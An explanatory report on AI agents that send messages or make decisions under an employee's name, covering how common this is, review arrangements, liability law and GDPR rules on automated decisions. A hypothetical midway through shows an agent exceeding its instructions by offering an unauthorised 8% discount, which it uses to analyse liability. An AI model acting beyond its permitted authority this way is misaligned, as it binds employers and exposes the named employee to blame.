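# Human Oversight of AI Systems That Act in an Employee's Name

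## What it means for an AI system to act in an employee's name

An AI system acts in an employee's name when other people receive its work under that employee's name, account or signature. For example, a customer may get a quotation from a sales manager's address, or a job applicant may get a message from a team leader declining to interview her. Software may have written both messages and sent them before anyone read them. The *named employee* is the person whose name is on the message, whether or not that person wrote it, read it or knew about it.

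Mail merges and out-of-office replies have gone out under employees' names for decades, but someone wrote that text in advance and knew roughly what every recipient would get. A large language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT, writes new text for each message, so nobody can check it until it is written. When the model can use tools such as email, a calendar and a customer database, it becomes an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a task in several steps, for instance by looking up an order, writing to the customer and moving a meeting.

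### Four kinds of action

In the mildest case, the system drafts a message and the employee, who may edit it first, sends it. The system can also send the message itself, without a person. The message looks the same to the recipient either way. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of the software tools that developers publish for agents, makes the same distinction between a language model alone, which can draft correspondence, and an agent with an email tool, which can send it. Accepting or declining a meeting invitation counts as sending, because the answer reaches another person as the employee's own.

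A system can also recommend which customer to call first or what discount to offer, and leave the choice to the employee. It makes the decision itself when, for example, it grants a refund. In many cases between these two, a person formally decides but the system has shaped the outcome. For example, an agent might sort 60 job applications and show a manager the six it ranks highest. The manager chooses whom to interview, but the agent's ranking has already ruled out the other 54 applicants. *The rise of the digital employee*, a briefing from the law firm Linklaters, lists recruitment, performance management, allocation of work, promotion and termination as areas where agents may make decisions about staff. It also reports that some businesses already include "digital employees" on their organisation charts.

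One email can do several of these things at once. "We can take 8% off if you sign by Friday" is both a sent message and a decision about price. An employer that sorts its AI tools by product will miss this, because the same mailbox agent can confirm a lunch and grant a discount.

### Common arrangements and how widespread they are

In the most familiar arrangement, an employee asks a writing assistant for a draft and sends it, mainly to save time. *Need or Reputation?*, a 2026 paper on how language models handle incoming requests, cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms and puts the saving at about two hours of email work a week. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent AI users surveyed by Gallup likewise say they spend less time writing, though most notice no change in mental effort.

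Surveys are the best measure of this arrangement. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's figures for the second quarter of 2026: 52% of US employees used AI in their role, and 15% of all employees used it daily. Among the AI users, 51% used it for writing and editing, which is about 27% of all employees. Even this includes occasional users, because Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at work a few times a year or more. Fast Company's *Your AI is emailing my AI* includes the claim that half of US workers use AI to write their messages, nearly twice the share the survey supports.

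Survey questions about email give similar numbers. For Fyxer's *The AI Productivity Trap* (2026), OnePoll surveyed 2,000 US office workers in May; the trade site TechInformed reports that 30% used AI to write emails and 22% to read them. Fyxer sells an email assistant, so it has an interest in the subject. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found in April that 20% of respondents had ever used AI to write an email, at work or elsewhere, and that 52% would not consider it. Use is higher in companies that pay for the tools. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages from 973 organisations and found that drafting messages was among the largest uses. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI, and the other two worked on the paper as paid OpenAI contractors.

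It is harder to establish how closely employees read the drafts. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about ten work tasks. They reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and only 6% with no change at all. Such light editing may mean that the drafts were good or that employees did not read them closely.

A second arrangement gives an agent access to the employee's mailbox. This is called *delegated access*, which means permission for software to act through a person's own account. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, for example, agents can list, read and search messages, send new ones, create, change and delete calendar entries, and accept or decline invitations. The sending tool has fields for the subject, body, recipients and level of importance, but none for whether a person has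 read the text.

Evidence on how many employees work this way is much weaker. Stein found that tools for acting, as opposed to reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, but software development made up 90% of the downloads behind those figures. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Neither study's figures measure how many employees let an agent use their mailbox. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) found that 69% of workers reported some step towards agents by their employer, but only 16% used the agentic tools they had.

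Vendи surveys differ on how much access AI has to work systems. *Barndoor.ai Finds That 50% of Knowledge Workers Are Giving Unsanctioned AI Access*, an undated press release, reports that half of the participants had connected AI to work applications and 28% used agents. In Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*, 76% said their preferred AI tools lacked access to company data or work context. None of these figures measures how many employees have agents that send email nobody has read. The Fast Company article describes a colleague who received such an email and calls the experience "still relatively unusual", which is a columnist's impression but probably a fair one.

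CBS News' *Can an AI agent cover for you while you're at the beach?*, citing the consultancy Korn Ferry, reports that "some companies" have agents handle basic correspondence and scheduling while staff are on holiday, but doesn't say how many. Korn Ferry's *Can AI Cover for Your Summer Vacation?* adds that the benefit depends largely on the tools an employee already uses. The absent employee is also the person best placed to notice an agent's mistakes. Moneywise's *Companies are using AI agents to cover for staff on vacation* reports a warning from Mark Beare of the security firm Malwarebytes about agents that perform badly when no human is there to correct them.

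The company Read AI markets its "Digital Twin" for use during holidays and medical leave. GeekWire's *Read AI rolls out digital twin that can respond to work emails* explains that a user copies the assistant into an email thread, and it can then find a meeting time, draft replies or answer questions using information from the user's meetings and files. Read AI offered it free to all of its 5 million monthly users, but how many of them use it is not clear from that figure. The assistant has its own name and address. Employers with managed workspaces can change the name and use their own domain, so an outsider may mistake the assistant for a human employee.

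The last arrangement is a trained imitation of the employee, which vendors also call a "digital twin". Josh Bersin's *Arriving Now The Digital Twin* (2025) describes one that his firm had tested for six months, built from emails, meetings, messages and documents. At Bloor Research, according to HCAMag's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, Richard Skellett fed his meetings, research and way of reasoning into a model that answers questions on his behalf. The firm now offers a twin to every new employee, and one covered a maternity leave without a temporary hire. Microsoft developed an internal version, DigitalMe, after attendees' questions had made readiness meetings unwieldy. These accounts describe individual firms and come mostly from people who favour the idea, so they can't be used to estimate how common imitations are.

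### What the name adds

A message sent in a person's name implies that this person wrote it, or at least considered it and agreed. How much that matters depends on what the recipient relies on. The Fast Company article reports that the insurer Allstate had AI draft roughly 50,000 claims messages a day, and that these were clearer and more empathetic than the ones its staff wrote. A claimant who wants to know which form to send probably loses nothing if AI wrote the reply. An employee's annual appraisal is different because, as the same article argues, it has value because her manager considered her work that year.

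An AI system that acts in an employee's name also affects that employee's reputation. Read AI's pitch is that the user gets the credit, not the twin, but the user also gets the blame. A customer who plans around a wrong delivery date will remember who signed the email. The employer has a stake too, because a price or contract term sent from a manager's account may bind the company. A specialist interviewed in MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* expects the employer to be held responsible for a twin's mistakes in most cases.

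In a hypothetical example of the differences, a sales manager's agent has access to her mailbox and handles 400 outgoing messages a week, or 80 each working day.

| Messages per week | Content | Invented instance |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | Scheduling notes and acknowledgements | "Thursday at 2 pm works for me." |
| 120 | Routine customer replies | How to download an old invoice |
| 32 | A price, delivery date or contract term | "We can deliver by 14 March." |
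| 8 | A person's job or application | A reply to an applicant for a sales post |

All 400 messages go out from the same address with the same signature. A wrong meeting time requires an apology, a wrong price may cost the company the difference, and a careless reply to an applicant may end her candidacy.

### Forms of review

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication than professional tasks. In their open-ended answers, many wanted the agent to do much of the work while a human kept oversight or final authority. Employers can arrange this oversight in several ways, which differ in what happens when nobody is paying attention.

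The *reviewer* is the person who checks the system's output. This is often the named employee, but it can be a colleague, and it has to be a colleague when the employee is absent.

Under *approval before sending*, the AI system sends or does nothing until a person has accepted that particular message or action. A standing instruction to "answer my routine mail" does not count as approval. If the sales manager spends the afternoon on a train without a connection, her quotation cannot go out until she is back online and approves it. An employee who presses send on an AI draft has also approved it in this sense, however briefly she looked at it.

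A *veto window* reverses the default, so the action goes ahead after a set delay, perhaps 30 minutes, unless a person stops it. If the manager is on the same train, the quotation goes out, and her silence doesn't show whether she read it and agreed or never saw it.

With *review after the fact*, the agent sends messages without a person reading them first, and someone later checks all of them or a sample. The reviewer can send a correction and change the agent's instructions, but cannot take back a price that a customer has already accepted. Sampling can also miss the most important messages when there are few of them. If the manager reads a random tenth of her agent's 400 messages each week, she will see none of the eight about jobs and applications in about 43% of weeks.

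## Who answers for what the system sends or does

A customer who gets a wrong price from the sales manager's address will expect her company to honour it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, any claim he has will normally be against the company. The legal reason for this varies, and it affects what the company can argue and what happens to the manager.

### How an act by software becomes the employer's act

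In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the *principal*, with the principal's consent and under its control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. A company that quotes a price through an AI agent is in much the same position as one that quotes it by fax.

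Agency law still matters, because the message carries the name of a person who does act for the company. Lawyers also use its ideas to work out how far a message binds an employer. A 2026 briefing on AI agents by the law firm Baker McKenzie distinguishes two kinds of authority. The first, *actual authority*, is what the principal has permitted, expressly or by implication. An employer that connects an AI agent to its price list and tells it to answer customers has authorised quotations from that list.

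*Apparent authority* depends on what the outsider sees. If the principal's words or conduct lead a customer reasonably to believe that someone may make an offer, the offer binds the principal even if it had privately forbidden it. For an AI agent, Baker McKenzie would look at the permissions, credentials and instructions that the company gave it, and at how the company presented its authority to customers. A mailbox with a sales manager's name and title on it is strong evidence for the customer. (Such permission does not necessarily extend to other companies' platforms.)

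*Vicarious liability* makes an employer answer for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. It is harder to apply when the manager never read the message, because she may have done nothing wrong and the software is not an employee. The claimant can then argue that the company itself was careless in setting up or supervising the system.

The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers contracts made by an "electronic agent", which the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing the action at the time. A contract is not invalid merely because such a program made it, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie thinks the definition is broad enough to cover today's AI agents, but the Act leaves courts to decide when an agent's action is attributable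 to a person.

State law fills much of that gap. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. The Act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a customer normally shows agreement by negotiating by email. A message then counts as a person's if it was that person's act, and the drafters included the acts of a person's software. Two programs can form a contract even if no human on either side knew about it.

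The drafters had simpler software in mind, such as a computer that orders stock when the inventory meets conditions its owner has set. In their view, the intention that a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. A language model can offer a term that nobody programmed, but an employer's argument that no intention lies behind such a term looks weak. The drafters foresaw software that learns and expected courts to adapt the definition, and the employer chose to let the system write to customers.

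The Act's rule on errors mostly protects the person dealing with the software. Suppose a customer types 1,000 units when she meant 100, and the company's AI agent gives her no chance to check or correct the order. She can cancel if she promptly tells the company, returns or destroys the goods as it reasonably instructs, and has had no benefit from them. A company whose AI agent quotes the wrong price cannot use this rule. Unless the two sides had agreed on an error-checking procedure that only the company followed, it has to rely on its contract and the general law of mistake, which is harder. A company can remove the customer's right to cancel under this rule by adding a confirmation step, which the drafters wanted to encourage.

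European courts can reach similar results through ordinary contract law. In a 2012 dispute over an airline's automated booking system, Germany's Federal Court of Justice attributed a computer-generated declaration to the business that used the computer. The court interpreted the declaration as a human recipient would understand it, regardless of how the software processed it. English law applies much the same test for apparent authority as American law.

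### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

The defendant can still present evidence that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. An employer could show, for example, that the customer would have lost the money anyway, or that the vendor had not fixed a known fault. The defendant can also raise any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason it should not be liable even if the claimant's account is true.

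The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude all evidence about what an AI system had done. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The committee's analyst knew of no defendant who had won with the forbidden argument and gave only one example of an attempt, from Canada, so the law is mainly preventive.

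### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot there replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-fare tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

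In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Rivers (2024), thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". A BBC article that the California analyst quoted presents "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words, but the phrase comes from Rivers's summary of the argument.

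Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the customer had reasonably relied on its misleading answer. Having the correct rule on another page did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced the text.

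The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees. (Two slips in the decision's arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt 20 dollars, since the fares it lists give damages of 670.88.)

The Air Canada ruling is instructive for employers because the result depended on the care the company had taken, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A customer misled by an email from a named employee would probably have a stronger case than Moffatt, who was misled by a chatbot, because the customer would think a person responsible for prices had written the email. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. However, Air Canada defended the case poorly, and a Canadian small-claims decision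 does not bind courts in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU.

### Mobley v. Workday

A pending US case concerns whether a company that supplies software can be the legal agent of an employer that uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. He got none of them, and was often rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argues that Workday became an agent when employers handed it part of their hiring.

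Judge Rita Lin allowed that theory to proceed in July 2024. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of *disparate impact*, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. She relied on the allegation that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way" (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026).

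Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions, and its spokesperson told ITPro that customers keep full control of hiring (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). Control is a difficulty for Mobley's side because a legal agent must act under the principal's control, and an employer cannot inspect a vendor's scoring model. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can change the settings, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract. If Chang is right, Workday's statement partly undermines its own defence, because a vendor whose customers keep full control fits the definition of an agent better. Workday's stronger argument is that its scores carry little weight in hiring decisions, though that may depend on how each employer used them.

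Federal policy has moved against such claims. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. In April an executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the agency theory survives because it depends on the wording of the statutes and on common law, which neither step changed.

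No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants with age claims join the case as a group. Workday had disclosed about 1.1 billion processed applications for the period, but far fewer people have joined, with the total at more than 15,000. On 22 June 2026 she refused most of Workday's request to dismiss newer claims. According to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, she also held that California law can apply to screening done from Workday's California headquarters for jobs elsewhere. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

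The applicants have since asked for class status for claims based on race, sex, age and disability. They argue that one trial can answer the question for everyone because Workday ran the same screening system for all its customers (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026 (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*) and also asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, the company contends that most customers never used one of the three disputed features, and Lin will hear the class request in March 2027.

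If Mobley wins, rejected applicants could sue the tool's vendor as well as the employer that used it, and the employer would still answer for its own hiring. Similarly, Linklaters warn that a UK employer cannot defend a discrimination claim by saying that it delegated the decision to AI.

### A discount that nobody authorised

Suppose the sales manager's AI agent writes to a customer, "We can take 8% off if you sign by Friday." The order is worth $50,000, so the discount would cost the company $4,000. The manager may grant discounts of up to 5%, and she has told the agent to quote list prices only. She does not see the message, and the customer signs on Thursday.

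The AI agent had no permission to make this offer, and the manager could not have given it permission. But the company made her a sales manager and let the AI agent write from her account, and 8% is an ordinary discount. A customer who did not know about the 5% limit could reasonably believe that she had approved the offer. The offer therefore probably binds the company through apparent authority. Under E-SIGN and the state statutes, the company cannot avoid being bound merely because no human read the offer.

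Small changes in the facts can alter the result.

| Change in the facts | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The company withdraws the offer on Wednesday, before the customer signs | Usually no discount. A US seller of goods may be unable to withdraw if it promised in a signed message to keep the offer open, and under German law an offer with a deadline normally stands until then. |
| The AI agent offers 80% | The company can probably escape, because the customer had reason to suspect a mistake. |
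| The customer's contract requires a director's signature for any discount | No discount, because the customer knew that the manager could not grant one. |
| The manager approved the message without reading it | The company probably still owes the discount, and she has to explain her approval. |

If the contract claim fails, the customer might argue, as Moffatt did, that he relied on a careless statement from the company, in his case by turning down a cheaper supplier. In California, the company could not defend itself by saying that its AI agent acted autonomously, but it could show that there was no cheaper supplier. Baker McKenzie knows of few US decisions that mention AI agents, so these are predictions from general rules.

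### When the named employee has to answer

An employee who openly makes a contract for her employer does not normally become a party to it. The sales manager therefore does not owe the customer $4,000, even though her name is in the signature.

The employee can be personally liable for her own wrongs at work, although claimants usually prefer to sue the employer. If she never read the message the AI agent sent, a claimant would have to identify something else she did carelessly, such as switching off a price check or leaving the agent running after complaints. For careless statements made on a company's behalf, English courts also require that the individual personally assumed responsibility towards the claimant. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords declined to hold a managing director liable because he had not done so.

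In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), which Chang discusses, the US federal appeals court for the western states held that supervisors are not personally liable under the main federal employment discrimination statute. The UK's Equality Act 2010, by contrast, can make an employee liable for discrimination alongside the employer, but only for something the employee did. Lawyers, brokers and some other professionals have additional duties for what they sign.

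Most employees are more likely to be disciplined than sued. Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A manager could lose her job over an email she never saw unless her contract or a union agreement protects her. British employers must act reasonably and follow a fair process when they dismiss someone, so they would have to consider what the manager could have done about the message.

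Disciplining an employee seems fair if she connected a tool that her employer had banned, or if she approved 50 messages in two minutes when she had time to read them. It is hard to defend if the IT department switched on the AI agent and she had no way to check its work. Under a veto window, where a message goes out after a delay unless she stops it, whether discipline is fair depends on whether she could have seen the message before the delay ran out.

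The employer might also try to recover its loss from her. English law has allowed this in principle since *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), although employers rarely do it. California, by contrast, requires employers to reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame can protect the system and its makers in a similar way.

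One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light in the control room had misled them about whether a valve was closed. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take control. They had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions because automation usually flew the plane.

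An approval button can have the same effect. If an employer asks the sales manager to approve 400 messages a week and gives her no time to read them, her approval does little to protect customers but makes her look responsible when something goes wrong.

The law generally makes the company pay a customer's claim, but that doesn't protect the employee from discipline afterwards. Under the California statute, a defendant can no longer blame the AI, but it can still present evidence that another person was at fault. A software vendor facing a claim could use such evidence to blame the employee who approved the message.

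A better objection is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. The case supports both sides, because the driver did neglect her job, but only she was prosecuted for a failure to which Uber had contributed.

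There is also some evidence that AI can draw blame away from people. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung, in *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), had participants talk through a messaging app with or without AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, those with the suggestions held the other person less responsible and put some of the blame on the AI. This probably would not help the sales manager, because a customer who sees only her signature doesn't know that an AI was involved.

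### What employer and employee should settle in writing

A written agreement can settle much of this before anything goes wrong. It should specify what the system may do under the employee's name, from which account and to whom. "Assist with correspondence" is too vague to be useful, but both sides can tell what is allowed from an instruction like "Confirm meetings and send copies of invoices, but never quote a price."

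The employee should consent to this separately from the general IT policy. In the EU and the UK, her consent will rarely satisfy data protection law, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The employer therefore usually needs another legal ground for using her personal data, and the agreement should name it.

An employee should be able to refuse to let the system act in her name, or withdraw her permission later, without losing pay or prospects. The agreement should specify how quickly the system stops after she withdraws, for example by the end of the working day. An employer can reasonably make AI drafting part of a job, but it has a weaker case for insisting that the system send messages she hasn't read, because recipients will treat them as her own statements.

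Laws on the use of names and likenesses give an employee some protection. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code requires consent before anyone knowingly uses a person's name, voice, signature or likeness to advertise or sell, and New York requires written consent for similar uses. These laws usually apply to advertisements, but they could cover a sales email sent in the name of an employee who never saw it. They probably don't cover a meeting confirmation. England has no general right to control the use of one's own name or image, so an employee there depends more on her contract and on data protection law.

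Imitating an employee from her past messages needs separate permission. The agreement should list which messages the employer may use, exclude private, medical and union correspondence, and state whether colleagues may consult the imitation and whether it works while she is on leave. Section 927 of California's Labor Code does not cover text-only imitations, but it may apply if the imitation copies her voice or face. Under that section, a contract term that lets a digital replica do work she would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented her.

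The employer should count review time as working time. Of the sales manager's 400 weekly messages, 40 concern prices, delivery dates, contract terms, jobs or applications. Reviewing these at three minutes each takes two hours a week. Reading all 400 at one minute each takes six hours and 40 minutes. If more messages arrive than she has time to read, the agreement should allow the rest to wait or go to a colleague.

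US law contains a possible model for *protection from blame*. Under *15 USC 7001*, insurance agents and brokers are not liable for defects in a contract's electronic procedures if they did not help design the procedures, followed them, and were not negligent or worse. An employer could likewise promise that, if the manager followed the procedure, she would not be disciplined for a message she had no chance to read or an error she could not reasonably have found. The employer should also cover her legal costs and any damages. She would still answer for approving something she had the time and information to judge.

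In some workplaces, the employer must also consult employee representatives. In Germany, the works council, which employees elect, has a say over technical systems that can monitor their behaviour or performance. That probably includes an AI agent that logs what a manager approved and when. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's claim over ChatGPT, but in that case staff used private accounts whose data the employer could not see. EU law requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult representatives about substantial changes in how work is organised. UK employees can request similar arrangements in firms with at least 50 employees. The EU AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. In the United States, an employer with a unionised workforce may have to bargain over introducing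 an AI agent.

Finally, the agreement should cover *what stops when she leaves*. On her last day, the system should lose access to her account and stop writing in her name, and the employer should delete any imitation of her by a fixed date. Doing this promptly also protects the company, because customers who haven't heard that she left can reasonably keep trusting messages from her address, and a discount offered after her departure may still bind the company.

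## Decisions about people: the human review the law requires

No general law requires a sales manager to read a price quotation before her AI agent sends it, but stricter rules cover the eight messages a week that concern someone's job or application. Several laws require a human to take part in such decisions, or give the affected person extra rights if no human took part. Most of these laws depend on whether a human had a real influence on the result. If no human did, the result is a *solely automated decision*, even if someone clicked a button.

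The EU has the oldest of these rules, and the United Kingdom relaxed its version in February 2026. The United States has no general federal requirement for human review of employment decisions, so employers there have to look to state law.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a practice with similarly significant effects. Although the article describes a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so an employer can break it even if the employee never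 objects.

An employer may fully automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

These exceptions rarely help with a dismissal. An employee's consent is rarely valid, and a manager can nearly always make the decision herself, so it is hard to argue that automation is necessary. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post has a better argument that automatic sifting is necessary. If the decision uses health data, the contract exception is not enough, and the employer needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so an employer should check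 the current text before relying on an exception.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines the practice as deciding about a person by technical means without *meaningful human involvement*. The word "meaningful", which does not appear in Article 22, comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 to stop companies from inventing a human role to escape the rule. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's output without influencing the result does not count as meaningful involvement.

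Under Articles 13 to 15, employers that make solely automated decisions about people must tell them so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

### Scores that others rely on: the SCHUFA ruling

A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied the bank with information and that the bank made the decision.

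On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to tell her.

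The ruling matters most to employers that buy scores from a vendor, as Workday's customers do. A vendor's score still falls under Article 22 if the recruiter who makes the final decision follows it almost every time. How the ruling applies to an employer that runs its own AI agent is less clear, because the employee can ask one company about both the score and the decision, which leaves no gap in protection to close. The 2018 guidelines lead to much the same result, however, because under them a reviewer who merely passes the output on does not count.

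The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. If managers accept 98 of every 100 recommendations, they may be approving them without looking, or the recommendations may be good. An employer can show which is true only by recording what the managers examined and why they rejected the other two.

### The fine on Uber

In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to working people and fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

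Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, and the authority found that some of those blocks were permanent. The French regulator CNIL worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. According to the Board, Uber has since stopped the violations.

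Uber disputes part of this account. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and the other four years. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover.

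Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. The judges may have to decide whether the permanent deactivations were automated, but the temporary suspensions are a problem for Uber in any case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, explains that the regulator saw a suspension as more than a change of account status because a blocked driver cannot earn money through Uber. An employer that lets an AI agent suspend staff "pending review" faces a similar difficulty, especially if the suspension is unpaid. Letting staff dispute the suspension afterwards doesn't mean that a human took part in the original decision.

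An earlier Uber case is closer to the situation of the manager who clicks a button. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the drivers' cases. The court was not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

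### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system of safeguards.

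Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B restricts significant decisions based entirely or partly on *special category data*, which includes data about health, ethnicity and trade union membership. Article 22C requires the employer to tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, get a human to intervene, and contest it. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

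A UK employer therefore has two lawful options, as the legal publisher Chambers explains. It can accept that a decision is solely automated and apply the safeguards, or it can make the human involvement meaningful. Having a human just click "approve" without applying the safeguards does not meet the requirements of either option.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should examine the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

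The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must also happen before the employer applies the decision to the person, so a dismissal reviewed only afterwards is still solely automated. The same is probably true if a manager has a window to veto the dismissal but does nothing. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. The employer should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

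In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. Although the manager relied on automated data, the ICO considers this meaningful human involvement because she reviewed the data and made the decision herself.

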